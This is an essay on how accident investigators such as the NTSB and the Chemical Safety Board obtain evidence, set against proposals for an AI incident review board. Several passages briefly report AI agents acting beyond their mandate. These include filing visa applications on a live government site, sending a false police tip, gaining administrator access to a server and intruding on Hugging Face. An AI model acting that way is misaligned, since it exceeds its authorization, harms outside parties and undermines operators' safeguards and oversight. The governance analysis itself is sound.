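Weaker oversight after the review may have mattered too. During the review, the CSB, OSHA and the plaintiffs could all put pressure on BP. Afterward, the panel had disbanded and its monitor answered to BP's own board. Outside pressure helped produce a frank report but was less effective at getting BP to apply it widely.

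BP then investigated the Deepwater Horizon accident itself and, according to the National Commission, kept the scope extremely narrow. Richard Sears, the commission's chief scientific adviser, said BP seemed to think the accident happened at 9:49 p.m. on April 20, although in some ways it began when the company designed the well in early 2009. Critics could make a similar point about the dates OpenAI chose for the METR review.

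### What could punish an AI company for refusing?

*Nuclear power a leader in safety*, a World Nuclear News article that covered the idea of an INPO for oil, points out that nuclear operators and offshore drillers both need the government's permission to operate. US law does not require a license to train an AI model, so the pressure on a developer has to come from elsewhere.

The most visible source of outside pressure is the White House accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and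 industry accord*).

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

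These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that missed the accord's deadline might be uncomfortable about breaking a promise to the president, but it would not break a law. The accord's deadlines also don't commit any company to let a review board in after an incident.

The task force has used stronger language about incidents. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after a practice version of the form failed to load. According to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, the task force then told AI developers to report such incidents at once and repair the damage promptly. The task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches,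 hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

A day later, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, investigate root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the organization is harmed. The June alert at OpenAI, when agents gained administrator access to an internal server, would probably count.

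This is close to what an investigator would want, but Hoefer identifies no penalty for ignoring either the demand or the practices. A duty to disclose immediately also does little good if the company is slow to notice the incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, but the company didn't detect it until late September, and the police heard about it in early October.

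The administration could back up its demands without a new statute, for example by refusing to buy AI services from a company that would not cooperate with a review, much as the nuclear insurer expects its customers to belong to INPO. That threat would work best on companies that want federal contracts, and only if the administration was willing to carry it out against a company it had just praised for signing the accord.

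Insurers could do the same job privately. Hoefer expects incident reports to help them learn which controls reduce risk, and a developer with poor controls might then pay higher premiums. But the nuclear arrangement works because utilities need the cover and the insurer can see INPO's grades. A rich AI company might prefer to bear its own losses. Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and notes that some researchers look to nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator liable and requires insurance or a government guarantee. A similar rule for AI would give insurers much more influence, and they could then make cooperation with a review board a condition of cover.

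Customers are a weaker source of pressure. Air travelers can stay away if planes crash, and in the 1950s only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, which gave Boeing a strong reason to improve safety. But the people harmed by a runaway AI agent may not be customers. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no Anthropic subscription to cancel. A large business customer could write cooperation with investigators into its contracts, but it would have to care about harm to other people.

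A plaintiff can obtain a company's documents under a judge's supervision, as the families and workers suing BP did, and the company faces penalties if it defies the judge's order. Regulators have similar leverage in their own investigations, and the EU's AI Office can seek fines. Neither courts nor regulators would punish a company simply for turning away a voluntary review board, but they can help the board indirectly by making the company think that the facts will come out anyway.

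Lawsuits also discourage candor because, as Hoefer points out, a frank incident report is useful to plaintiffs too. Victims also have to know whom to sue. Hugging Face did not know that its intruders were OpenAI's agents for a week after it shut them out.

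## Does a subpoena get evidence that cooperation does not?

The Deepwater Horizon blowout of April 2010 comes close to an experiment on this question, because two federal bodies investigated it and only one could issue subpoenas. President Obama's National Commission depended on cooperation. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) issued subpoenas, which Transocean, the rig's owner, fought in court for years.

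BP was drilling the Macondo well about 50 miles off Louisiana, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the oil and gas into the rock at the bottom. The cement failed, the crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them, and gas reached the rig and exploded. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can close off a well, did not stop the flow.

| Date | National Commission (no subpoena power) | CSB (subpoena power) |
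| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2010 | President Obama creates the commission | |
| June–July 2010 | House votes to give it subpoena power; Senate Republicans block the bill | Starts its inquiry in July, at the request of members of Congress |
| November 2010 | Presents preliminary findings at public hearings | Sends Transocean its first two subpoenas |
| January 2011 | Publishes its final report | |
| March–April 2011 | | Sends three more subpoenas |
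| October 2011 | | Transocean refuses to comply and the government goes to court |
| March 2013 | | District judge rules against Transocean |
| July 2013 | | Appeals court refuses to put the order on hold |
| June 2014 | | Publishes the first two volumes of its report |
| September 2014 | | Appeals court upholds the subpoenas |
| April 2016 | | Completes its report |

### What the commission learned by asking

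The House passed the subpoena bill by 420 votes to 1. In the Senate, Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican, objected to it, but said he was doing so for another member of his party, according to an article that the Society of Environmental Journalists excerpted. The commission still lacked that power in November, when its chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, said at a hearing, "I can't subpoena people and put them under oath. I wish I could," according to the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Markey, Capps Point to Oil Spill Commission's Lead Counsel's Testimony* (2010). Ed Markey, who chaired the select committee, now sponsors the Senate bill for an AI board with subpoena power.

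Bartlit's team learned a great deal anyway. BP's engineers for the well met the team repeatedly, and BP shared the documents behind its internal investigation, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel’s Report* (2011). Rig workers, cementers and equipment suppliers agreed to talk. Halliburton voluntarily provided samples of its cement materials, and Chevron lent the team a testing service and a group of specialists. The team's tests raised further doubts about the cement mixture, so Halliburton's cooperation helped to show that its own work was poor.

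Bartlit's team traced every technical failure to management errors at the companies involved, and specified which company had made which mistakes. Some of Halliburton's internal tests had shown that the cement design was unstable. BP had kept changing its plans until the last minute, which confused its own employees and the rig crew. Transocean had not told the crew what it had learned from a recent, similar near miss.

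It could not say exactly why the cement had failed, and it reached no conclusion about the blowout preventer because a Norwegian engineering firm was still examining the device for the government. A subpoena probably would not have settled either question sooner.

Critics worried more about the human side of the accident. In *The Power of Subpoena*, the consumer group Public Citizen asked how an experienced crew could have missed critical warning signs, and complained that the commission had to rely on the companies' cooperation instead of sworn testimony. The complaint was partly right, since the CSB later learned more about the crew's decisions from a 2016 trial. Rig workers testified there who had earlier invoked their Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. But the commission could not have forced those workers to talk in 2010 even with subpoena power, because a witness who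 is compelled to appear can still decline to answer for fear of prosecution.

By 2011 Bartlit's team was less concerned about lacking subpoena power, writing that this "did not meaningfully hinder" its investigation. The team was judging its own work, but its explanation is plausible. It had let the companies see its preliminary findings and dispute them in public, which gave them a reason to take part.

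The commission also had help from a joint investigation with more authority, which the Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator were running under express legal powers. Transocean had already given that investigation many records. A company that refused to cooperate with the commission would have had to assume that the commission might get some of the same evidence from the joint investigation, much as BP could assume during the Baker Panel's review that the plaintiffs' documents would come out.

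Bartlit's team did not recommend that others copy its method. It pointed out that few offshore accidents will ever get a presidential commission, and it wanted the rest investigated by a standing body with the power to compel testimony and evidence. That body would also have technical expertise, experienced investigators and a focus on facts instead of legal liability. The team suggested the NTSB as a model.

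### Why Transocean refused

The CSB's five subpoenas asked Transocean for everything its internal investigators had collected, the records it had given to the joint investigation, and written answers to questions. Transocean complied in part, but on October 12, 2011, after almost a year of negotiation, it told the government that it would not hand over the rest.

Transocean mainly argued that the CSB had no authority to investigate the accident. By law the CSB investigates releases into the air from a "stationary source," and it may not investigate some marine oil spills. Transocean said that its rig was a vessel and the accident was an oil spill, so the NTSB should investigate. In *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc* (2013), Judge Lee Rosenthal of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas disagreed. She reasoned that the CSB was studying the gas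 and the explosion, which came before any oil reached the sea. She also found that the NTSB had no jurisdiction that far from the coast over a Swiss-owned rig registered in the Marshall Islands.

The appeal depended partly on a comma in the statute, which bars the CSB from investigating "marine oil spills, which the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate." Read strictly, the comma makes the sentence exclude all marine oil spills. Judge Reavley (2014), in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, read "which" as "that," so the sentence excluded only the spills that the NTSB could investigate. He also held that the drilling installation as a whole was stationary, since the rig had used its thrusters to stay over the well for about two months.

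Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the rig was not a stationary source because, like a hovering helicopter, it stays in one place but is always in motion. Jones also noted that the CSB had never before tried to investigate an offshore oil spill in the twenty years since Congress created it. The majority's reading makes better sense of the whole statute, but the dissent shows that Transocean's case was not frivolous.

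Transocean's reason for resisting is harder to see. The company told the appeals court that it had no privacy interest in the documents, many of which were already public. The judges who refused to put the order on hold found it "remarkable" that Transocean had still resisted for about 31 months, according to the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (2013). The company may have cared less about these documents than about keeping the CSB off its other rigs, but this is a guess.

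### What the delay cost

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) finished its report almost six years after the blowout, partly because the Transocean lawsuit lasted for years and used up a significant share of the small agency's resources. *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) also gives other reasons for the delay. The CSB normally starts work within a day or two of an accident but did not begin this inquiry until July 2010. Congress gave it no extra money for the largest investigation in its history. Other parties blocked it from taking a full part in testing the blowout preventer, so it had to analyze the data afterward.

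Transocean began to comply in 2013, and the CSB learned from its records, together with documents that emerged from the private lawsuits over the spill, how vaguely BP and Transocean had divided responsibility for safety. Both sets of documents became available that year, and the agency did not say how much each contributed. The commission had already found in 2011 that BP supervised its contractors badly and that Transocean had not passed on its lessons. The subpoenaed records seem to have added detail to what investigators broadly knew.

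A lead investigator at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) swore that the agency needed the documents Transocean was withholding to complete its report, and the district court found that Transocean had not given some of them to any other agency.

The CSB's most useful discovery was that the blowout preventer had hidden faults before the rig lowered it to the well, and that the industry's normal tests had not revealed them. The agency warned that other preventers of similar design would keep having such faults unless the industry changed how it tested them. The discovery depended on the last phase of equipment testing, which most of the other investigators had not waited for, so the CSB made it more by taking longer than by using its legal power.

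Waiting also carries risks. The commission explained most of the accident within nine months, while other companies were still drilling with similar equipment and habits. The Fifth Circuit refused to delay the order, warning that the CSB might otherwise miss its chance to prevent the same kind of accident.

### Boeing had no records to hand over

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills a space where some versions of the plane have an emergency exit. The cabin lost pressure, and seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

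Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug and put it back before the plane entered service. To identify them, the NTSB asked for the records of the work, a list of everyone who reported to the manager of the door crew, and security video from the factory.

Two months later, on March 6, the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told a Senate committee that the board still had no answer. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, then wrote to Boeing demanding its full and immediate cooperation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Boeing*. Boeing soon sent a list of names but did not identify who on it had worked on the plug, as AirlineGeeks' *NTSB* (2024) reported. Homendy called Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, who said the company had no records of the work. In a statement to Good Morning America, Boeing promised to keep supporting the investigation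 in a "transparent and proactive fashion."

The security footage was also gone. Boeing told the NTSB that it keeps such footage for only 30 days, according to UPI (2024). The plane was already carrying passengers when the plug came off, so Boeing had probably recorded over the video before the accident.

The NTSB has had subpoena power since it became an independent board, and a subpoena might have produced the list of names sooner. It could not have produced the form or the video, because nobody had filled in the form or kept the video. Publicity worked for the list, the only one of the three that Boeing had, since it arrived shortly after the Senate hearing.

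The board still explained the accident. Boeing's procedures reserved work on door plugs for specific technicians, and none of them was on duty when somebody closed this one. Because nobody documented the job properly, nobody inspected it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. The missing paperwork, which had looked like an obstacle to the investigation in March 2024, was part of the explanation the board announced in June 2025.

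Investigators could ask for those records because they knew that Boeing's procedures required them. They have much more trouble getting a document they have never heard of, such as the study that Boeing withheld while the NTSB was investigating the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. Even a board with strong legal powers has to know roughly what to ask for, and it often learns that from people who choose to talk.

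### The FAA called some questions out of scope

Government agencies also hold back evidence. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The NTSB needed safety records from the FAA, which runs air traffic control.

At a public meeting on January 27, 2026, NTSB safety specialist Jana Price described investigators' difficulties getting data from the FAA. The FAA first supplied some figures on near midair collisions, but they did not match what the investigators expected. The investigators then asked for more detail from a federal database that helps identify collision risks. Officials referred them to the FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which declined to provide the data because it was concerned about duplicating work. The FAA told the investigators that some of their other requests were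 "out of scope." Homendy summarized one exchange as "they basically told you no," according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026).

On paper, the NTSB has strong powers to get evidence from other federal agencies. Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets it publish notice of an inquiry and then order any federal agency to submit a written report and answer questions related to the board's work. The public can inspect the answers. But the clause that lets the board go to court applies when "a person" disobeys, and a judge might well decide that an agency such as the FAA is not a person. Even if the clause clearly covered agencies, enforcing it would mean one part of the federal government suing another.

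Homendy complained in public instead, and the board finished its investigation with the evidence it had. It found more than 15,200 occasions since 2021 when helicopters and airliners came too close near the airport, including 85 close calls. On one helicopter route, the gap between a helicopter and a landing plane could shrink to 75 feet. After a near miss in the same place in 2013, a working group recommended that the FAA remove or relocate the route. NTSB investigator Brian Soper said the FAA chose not to, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026).

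The board could do this because several FAA and industry systems had recorded the close encounters, so no single office could hide the pattern. FAA staff also told investigators that air traffic control managers discouraged reports that made a facility look bad and that employees feared retaliation. Nobody outside the FAA can say whether the data it withheld would have changed the findings.

### What a board may publish

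Companies say they resist investigators mainly because competitors might learn their secrets and plaintiffs might use the evidence against them. Congress dealt with both concerns when it wrote the NTSB's rules.

Under section 1114 of Title 49, anyone who identifies a record that the NTSB has received can ask for a copy at a reasonable cost. Trade secrets are the exception. The board may publish them only for safety reasons and after hearing the company's objections, though it need not wait for those objections if the delay would be dangerous. It must release trade secrets in a way designed to keep the information as confidential as possible.

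Congress separately protects safety information that companies give the NTSB voluntarily. If the information is unrelated to an accident investigation, the board must keep it private whenever it finds that publishing it would discourage others from sharing the same type of information. The rule does not help a company under investigation, but it lets the board promise confidentiality to companies that come forward before an accident.

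Cockpit recordings get the strictest protection. The board may not release the audio or a full transcript. It publishes only the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its factual reports. It can refer to a recording at any time to support a safety recommendation, so the public can follow its reasoning without hearing the crew.

Under these rules the company can argue for secrecy but the board decides, whereas OpenAI made the final decision on what non-public information METR could publish.

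A different provision, 49 U.S.C. 1154, prohibits using any part of the board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident. The CSB's statute has a similar ban. One reason for such a rule is that the board reaches its conclusions without a trial, so the companies have had no chance to cross-examine the witnesses the board relied on. Another is that every company in an investigation would fight over the wording of the probable cause if a jury were going to read it.

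The ban on using the Chemical Safety Board's findings covers only its report, so plaintiffs can still demand a company's documents, and a helpful report may show them where to look. This may be why the ban seems to have done little to reassure the companies after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. The board wrote that possible legal consequences had limited the information BP and Transocean gave investigators and the public. Transocean refused to comply with the board's subpoenas even though the ban applied to it.

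### Would a limited subpoena go unused?

Greene wants the CSRB to have a limited subpoena under outside supervision, and expects its mere existence to make most companies cooperate.

The Deepwater Horizon case supports most of this. The CSB collected almost a million documents from 24 companies and other parties, and reported that most of the companies involved, including BP, had cooperated. Only one important company refused outright. Nobody knows how many would have cooperated if the CSB had lacked subpoena power, but a ratio of 23 to 1 is roughly what Greene's theory predicts.

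The exception was Transocean, the company with the most witnesses on the rig. It knew about the subpoena power but resisted because it had a reasonable argument that the power did not cover its rig. Subpoena power deters resistance only when a company expects to lose quickly in court. Federal courts set a low bar for these subpoenas: an agency must show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the material may be relevant, that it does not already have the information, and that it followed its own procedures. Even so, the district court took more than 17 months to rule, and the appeals court took almost 18 more.

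Greene's safeguards could give companies more grounds to challenge a subpoena. If outside officials must approve each subpoena, a company can also challenge the approval, since a court will check whether the agency followed its procedures. If the power covers only some incidents, the company can argue that its incident isn't one of them. A new AI board would be especially vulnerable to such challenges because no court would yet have ruled on the limits of its authority. For example, a developer could spend a long time disputing what counts as critical infrastructure under Markey's bill.

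Safeguards are still worth having, since a board with unlimited power to search a company's files would be dangerous. The better remedy is to shorten disputes over subpoenas. Transocean asked the Fifth Circuit for a delay, claiming that handing over the documents would make its appeal pointless. The court refused, answering that if the company won, a court could order the CSB to return them. Congress could write this approach into a board's statute by requiring companies to comply first and litigate afterward, with their documents returned if they win.

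This would be harder on a company with real secrets. Transocean had said it did not care about confidentiality, and the judges contrasted its position with the FBI's in an older case, where handing documents to a newspaper would have ended their confidentiality forever. An AI developer could argue that its position was closer to the FBI's, because officials who have read about an unreleased training method cannot unlearn it. A judge might then be more willing to put the order on hold. The board could answer that argument better if it had already bound itself to rules like the NTSB's on trade secrets.

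Preserving evidence may matter more than winning a subpoena case quickly. Before sending any subpoenas, the CSB asked Transocean to preserve evidence, and the records were still useful when they finally arrived in 2013. The NTSB would have gained little from a fast court ruling against Boeing, because the factory video was probably gone before the accident.

### Does legal power end candor?

Subpoena power could also discourage people from volunteering information. Bartlit's experience seems to support this, since many people spoke freely to the commission when it could not compel them.

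BP is the best test because it dealt with both investigations. It cooperated with the commission, which had no subpoena power, and with the CSB, which did. BP is only one company, and it may have cooperated without being candid, but it still helped investigators who had subpoena power. The CSB complained about the companies' fear of lawsuits and some rig workers' fear of prosecution, but the commission's witnesses faced the same dangers.

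Greene's account of the Salt Typhoon intrusion supports the same conclusion. The hacked telecommunications companies feared that CISA would pass what they said to the CSRB, and they were more comfortable talking to the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Greene found this astonishing, since the FBI investigates crimes and CISA's only job is to help defend against hackers. The companies seem to have cared much more about where their information would go than about how much legal power the person asking for it had.

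If that is right, a board can protect candor by controlling what happens to information after someone shares it. Greene would bar agencies that help a victim during an attack from sharing what they learn with the board unless the victim consents or an existing law requires it. He would also have the board wait until an attack is over before starting its review, so that a company does not have to fight off hackers and answer investigators at the same time.

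Those promises would increase the board's need for subpoena power, because it could not use CISA's files on a breach. It would have to ask the company again, often months later, and if the company refused, the board could not get the information without a subpoena.

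## Do ties to industry distort what a board finds?

The people best able to explain a board's evidence often work for the company under investigation. The NTSB lets them help with its investigations but gives them no part in its conclusions. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) gave people from technology companies a vote. METR's investigators did not work for OpenAI, but in the July review they could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them.

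### How the NTSB uses company experts

According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the agency has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus another 500 accidents in other kinds of transport. It has relied on outside experts since it opened in 1967. Jim Hall, then its chairman, doubted in *Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman* (1998) that it could finish investigations on time without them unless it had far more resources.

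The NTSB's investigator-in-charge chooses the parties. Each must have a connection to the accident through its staff, activities or products, and must be able to provide people who have useful technical knowledge. The FAA takes part in every aviation investigation by law, but no company has a right to join. In the investigation of the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, the parties included the FAA, the Army, PSA Airlines, GE Aerospace and Sikorsky. A party can send engineers, pilots or mechanics, but not lawyers, insurers or anyone who represents people with claims over the accident.

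Each company representative signs the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which makes three main demands:

- Neither the representative nor the company may withhold any information relevant to the investigation.
- The representative must be there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation.
- The company must not later claim legal privilege in a lawsuit over records it received through the investigation.

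Federal agencies' staff do not sign the party agreement, though NTSB rules place the same limits on the FAA as on other parties. The FAA still declined to supply some of the data that investigators wanted after the Washington collision.

The experts join groups that each study one subject, such as the aircraft's structure or its flight recorders. An NTSB investigator leads every group. The members examine the wreckage, write their notes together and sign them before they leave. Anyone who disputes a passage can write an objection beside it. The leader later turns the notes into a factual report. The members check the draft, but the leader does not need their agreement.

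Parties to an NTSB investigation learn a great deal by taking part. Each one appoints a coordinator, who receives every group's notes and attends the regular progress meetings. The NTSB may even show one party another's confidential information, though it has to keep that information as private as it can, according to the federal rule on FindLaw.

In exchange, the experts accept limits on what they can share. During fact-finding, they need the investigator-in-charge's permission to tell colleagues outside the investigation what they have learned. The NTSB (2024) keeps the companies' lawyers and press officers out of progress meetings. A party that gives investigative information to the media can lose its place in the investigation, and with it the chance to learn early what may be wrong with its product and start to fix it.

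The companies' role shrinks once the NTSB starts to analyze the facts, which its staff do without the parties. A party may submit proposed findings and recommendations, with copies to the other parties, and the NTSB adds them to the public file. The board's members then discuss the final report at a public meeting, where the parties may watch but not speak to them.

Some parties wanted more than this in the 1990s. A commission under Norman Mineta, a former congressman, recommended letting them contribute to the analysis because it expected this to raise everyone's confidence in the result. Hall thought it would raise the parties' confidence but make victims' families and other outsiders more suspicious.

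### The study that Boeing did not hand over

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, broke up over the Atlantic near Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The NTSB eventually concluded that fuel vapor had exploded in the center wing tank, according to ISHN's *NTSB turns down bid to reopen TWA Flight 800 investigation*. Investigators needed to know how hot that tank could get.

In 1980, Boeing had studied the heating of such a tank on the E-4B, the military version of the 747. The NTSB did not receive the study until June 1999, almost three years after the crash. Boeing officials had told the NTSB that the temperature inside the 747's tank could not rise above a certain level, but later tests by Boeing and the NTSB did not support that claim.

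Congress asked its investigative agency, the GAO, to find out what had gone wrong, and GAO's *Transportation Safety* (1999) reports the explanations. Air Force officials, who also had the study, said they had not withheld it intentionally and had thought it concerned the plane's readiness for missions, not safety. However, they had put it on the agenda of a team reviewing safety procedures. Boeing's commercial division said the study was of limited use because the two planes differ inside, but admitted that it would have given the NTSB some initial data. According to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999), Boeing blamed a miscommunication between its commercial and military divisions.

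These explanations may be true, since a large company can easily lose track of a 16-year-old study in another division. But Salon also reported that Boeing officials had discussed the study openly at a conference on the military plane, and that it took a senator, the GAO and a freedom-of-information request to get it released.

The NTSB's chairman and its director of aviation safety told the GAO that having the study in 1996 would have saved time and resources. They also thought the board might have issued its fuel tank recommendations sooner. The NTSB still identified the tank as the source of the explosion in its final report, *In-flight Breakup Over The Atlantic Ocean, Trans World Airlines Flight 800* (2000). The missing study therefore delayed the investigation without changing the cause the board found, but the delay mattered because airlines kept flying similar planes.

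The party system is less clearly to blame. If the NTSB had shut Boeing out, it would have lost the help of Boeing's engineers, and the company would have had even less reason to volunteer an old military study. The greater danger was that investigators would believe Boeing's claim about the tank's temperature because it came from the people who had designed the plane. They discovered the problem by running tests. A board that relies on company experts needs enough money and skill of its own to run such tests.

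### Do the parties keep one another honest?

Mineta defended the party system differently. He told Salon that every party wants to avoid blame, so the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union push in different directions, and each has to convince the others. He said he could not recall a case in which anyone had found a party withholding information. Salon published this a month after the GAO's report on Boeing, though Mineta may have meant only the years he oversaw the NTSB in Congress, which Salon says ended in 1991.

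His argument works when another party knows enough to object. An airline can contradict a manufacturer about how pilots fly a plane, but it can't cite a study it has never seen. TWA had no obvious way to learn about research on an Air Force plane.

The argument also assumes that the parties want different things. After United Airlines Flight 585 crashed in Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, the NTSB narrowed the possible causes to the wind and the rudder mechanism. Neither Boeing nor United would have welcomed a finding against the rudder. While the companies were examining the rudder system, key parts of it disappeared for months, then turned up at a United facility in San Francisco. The NTSB considered this an honest mistake. Later the companies found another 737 with rudder problems and ran tests before telling the NTSB, which publicly criticized them for it.

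Boeing did eventually help solve the rudder problem. Its own tests showed that the rudder could jam, and it took the results to the NTSB, although the redesign and repairs cost well over $100 million. Hall cited this as proof that the party system worked. Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for some of the Flight 800 families, gave Boeing credit but said the public "should not have to depend on the good faith of a defendant."

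Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator who had led a group of party members, was harsher. When Salon asked whether he had seen them delay, shade the facts or mislead investigators, he answered, "All the time." He also thought companies used their place in the investigation to prepare for lawsuits. The form the parties sign forbids this, but it also states that facts from an investigation may later appear in court, and a company's engineer will still know those facts when its lawyers start work.

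O'Reilly wanted the NTSB to let experts working for victims' families join its investigations as parties. Carl Vogt, a former NTSB chairman, replied that the board's job is to find out what happened, not who is liable. Cynthia Lebow, who led a study of the NTSB at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, feared that lawyers would rush to sign up clients. She also said families have no technical knowledge of how planes are built, which is a weak reply because O'Reilly was asking for seats for the families' experts. Vogt's answer is better, but his concern would also apply to a manufacturer that treats the investigation as the first stage of its defense.

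### What RAND proposed

Hall asked RAND to examine the party system in 1998, about a year before Boeing's study reached the NTSB. A series of difficult investigations, including Flight 800, had already strained the system. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) found that it works well in most circumstances, but they warned that the parties' conflicts of interest could damage, or appear to damage, an investigation's integrity.

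The potential losses from a crash had grown, and the NTSB's findings had become more important in court, so companies had more reason to steer an investigation. Aircraft were also becoming harder to understand. Lebow told Congress in 1999 that major accidents would be fewer but far more complex.

Much of RAND's concern was about the NTSB itself. Lebow testified that NTSB staff worked 52 hours a week, against an industry average of 42, and that 40 percent of its most experienced employees reported doing no training. An overworked investigator who gets no training will struggle to notice when a manufacturer's engineer gives a bad answer. Kahl (2001), who reviewed RAND's study in *The Book Shelf* for an advocacy group concerned with air disasters, wrote that investigators must ask the right question and be able to tell whether the answer is right.

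RAND wanted the NTSB to improve its own training and staffing and to add experts with no stake in the result, but it did not propose ending the party system. Academics and private consultants would become full participants in investigations. The NTSB would first survey federal laboratories, universities and independent companies to find out who could help, then sign standing agreements with them. According to Kahl, RAND also suggested letting outsiders, such as victims' lawyers, ask the NTSB to reconsider a case if a lawsuit uncovered new evidence. This could show the board documents it had not known to request.

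The NTSB adopted only part of the plan for outside experts. By January 2007 it had a formal agreement with NASA, worked closely with several military laboratories and often consulted academics. But these experts supported investigations from the outside and took part less fully than manufacturers, airlines and unions did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The NTSB's guidance to parties lets outside consultants join investigative groups only in "extremely rare circumstances."

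### Lobbying the people who vote

The crash of American Airlines Flight 587 in New York in November 2001 showed another way for companies to influence a report. The plane, an Airbus, lost its vertical stabilizer, the upright part of its tail. American could blame Airbus's design of the rudder controls, and Airbus could blame the way American trained its pilots.

Ellen Engleman Conners, who chaired the NTSB, said both companies put board members under intense pressure over the report's conclusions and wording. She maintained that lobbying had never changed the outcome of an investigation but had caused delays.

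NTSB staff had recommended an order for the factors that caused the crash. In a split vote, the board then rearranged them to put more weight on the rudder controls and less on American's training, a change American had reason to welcome. Two members, Carol Carmody and Richard Healing, dissented because they thought the new order played down the effect of the training on the pilot's actions. The argument for the change was that it matched the final report's new recommendations, because the NTSB had already issued its recommendations on training.

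We can't tell from this whether the lobbying worked. Either order would have pleased one of the companies, so a result that suited American is not evidence that American caused it. The Congressional Research Service made the narrower point that the public might suspect a link and lose trust in the NTSB and the party system.

The case is still a warning for anyone who copies the NTSB's rules, because keeping companies out of the drafting does not stop them from contacting the members who vote. Federal law requires the members to meet in public on most accident matters, which exposes their votes and reasons. A new board could also require its members to publicly list their contacts with the companies under review. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider more formal rules on such contacts, but did not specify them.

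### When people from industry have a vote

The CSRB went further than the NTSB by giving people from technology companies a vote on its findings. Its main protection against conflicts of interest was recusal, which Greene says happened often because of members' ties to technology companies.

Recusal can remove the people a review most needs. A board of 15 to 20 people has few spare experts in any one technology. The problem is worse when the company under review is large, because more of the members will have done business with it.

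A board member with ties to the company under review may be too kind to it, while a member who works for a competitor may be too harsh. A rule that covers only ties to the company would miss the competitor. Heather Adkins, the deputy chair of the CSRB's first review, was a vice president at Google, which competes with Microsoft in email and cloud services. The board's Microsoft report compared the company's security with that of Google, Amazon and Oracle. If an employee of any of those companies had voted on such a report, Microsoft could have dismissed it as a competitor's opinion, even if it was accurate.

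A board member from one company might also see confidential evidence about a competitor's products and plans. The NTSB has the same problem when it shares one party's secrets with another, but it decides what each party sees and can expel a party that breaks the rules. A voting member, however, needs to see all the important evidence. Senator Mark Warner's AI bill would not fully solve this, because it would only stop members from voting when they or their employers would benefit directly.

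Greene proposes letting the board add temporary voting members for a particular review. The CSRB can already bring in experts on a specific technology, but it cannot easily give them a vote. Temporary members would replace some of the knowledge lost when members recuse themselves. Conflicts would also be easier to avoid, because the board could choose these members after it knew which company it was reviewing.

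These experts may not need a vote. The NTSB gets the knowledge it needs from people who have no say in the conclusion, and the CSRB could do the same with its temporary experts. A vote would help if recusals left too few members to decide a case, or if the remaining members could not follow the technical argument well enough to judge it. Otherwise, it would mostly let existing members influence the result by choosing who joins them.

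### Who lets reviewers into an AI company?

An AI board could have no industry members and still depend on the industry for access, as METR did in July. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made longer-term arrangements with outside reviewers. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* on October 15, and OpenAI described its own in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in mid-November.

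| | Access | Who writes the report | What the company can do to the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parties in an NTSB investigation | NTSB can demand records and go to court | NTSB | Check the facts, propose findings and object to the release of trade secrets |
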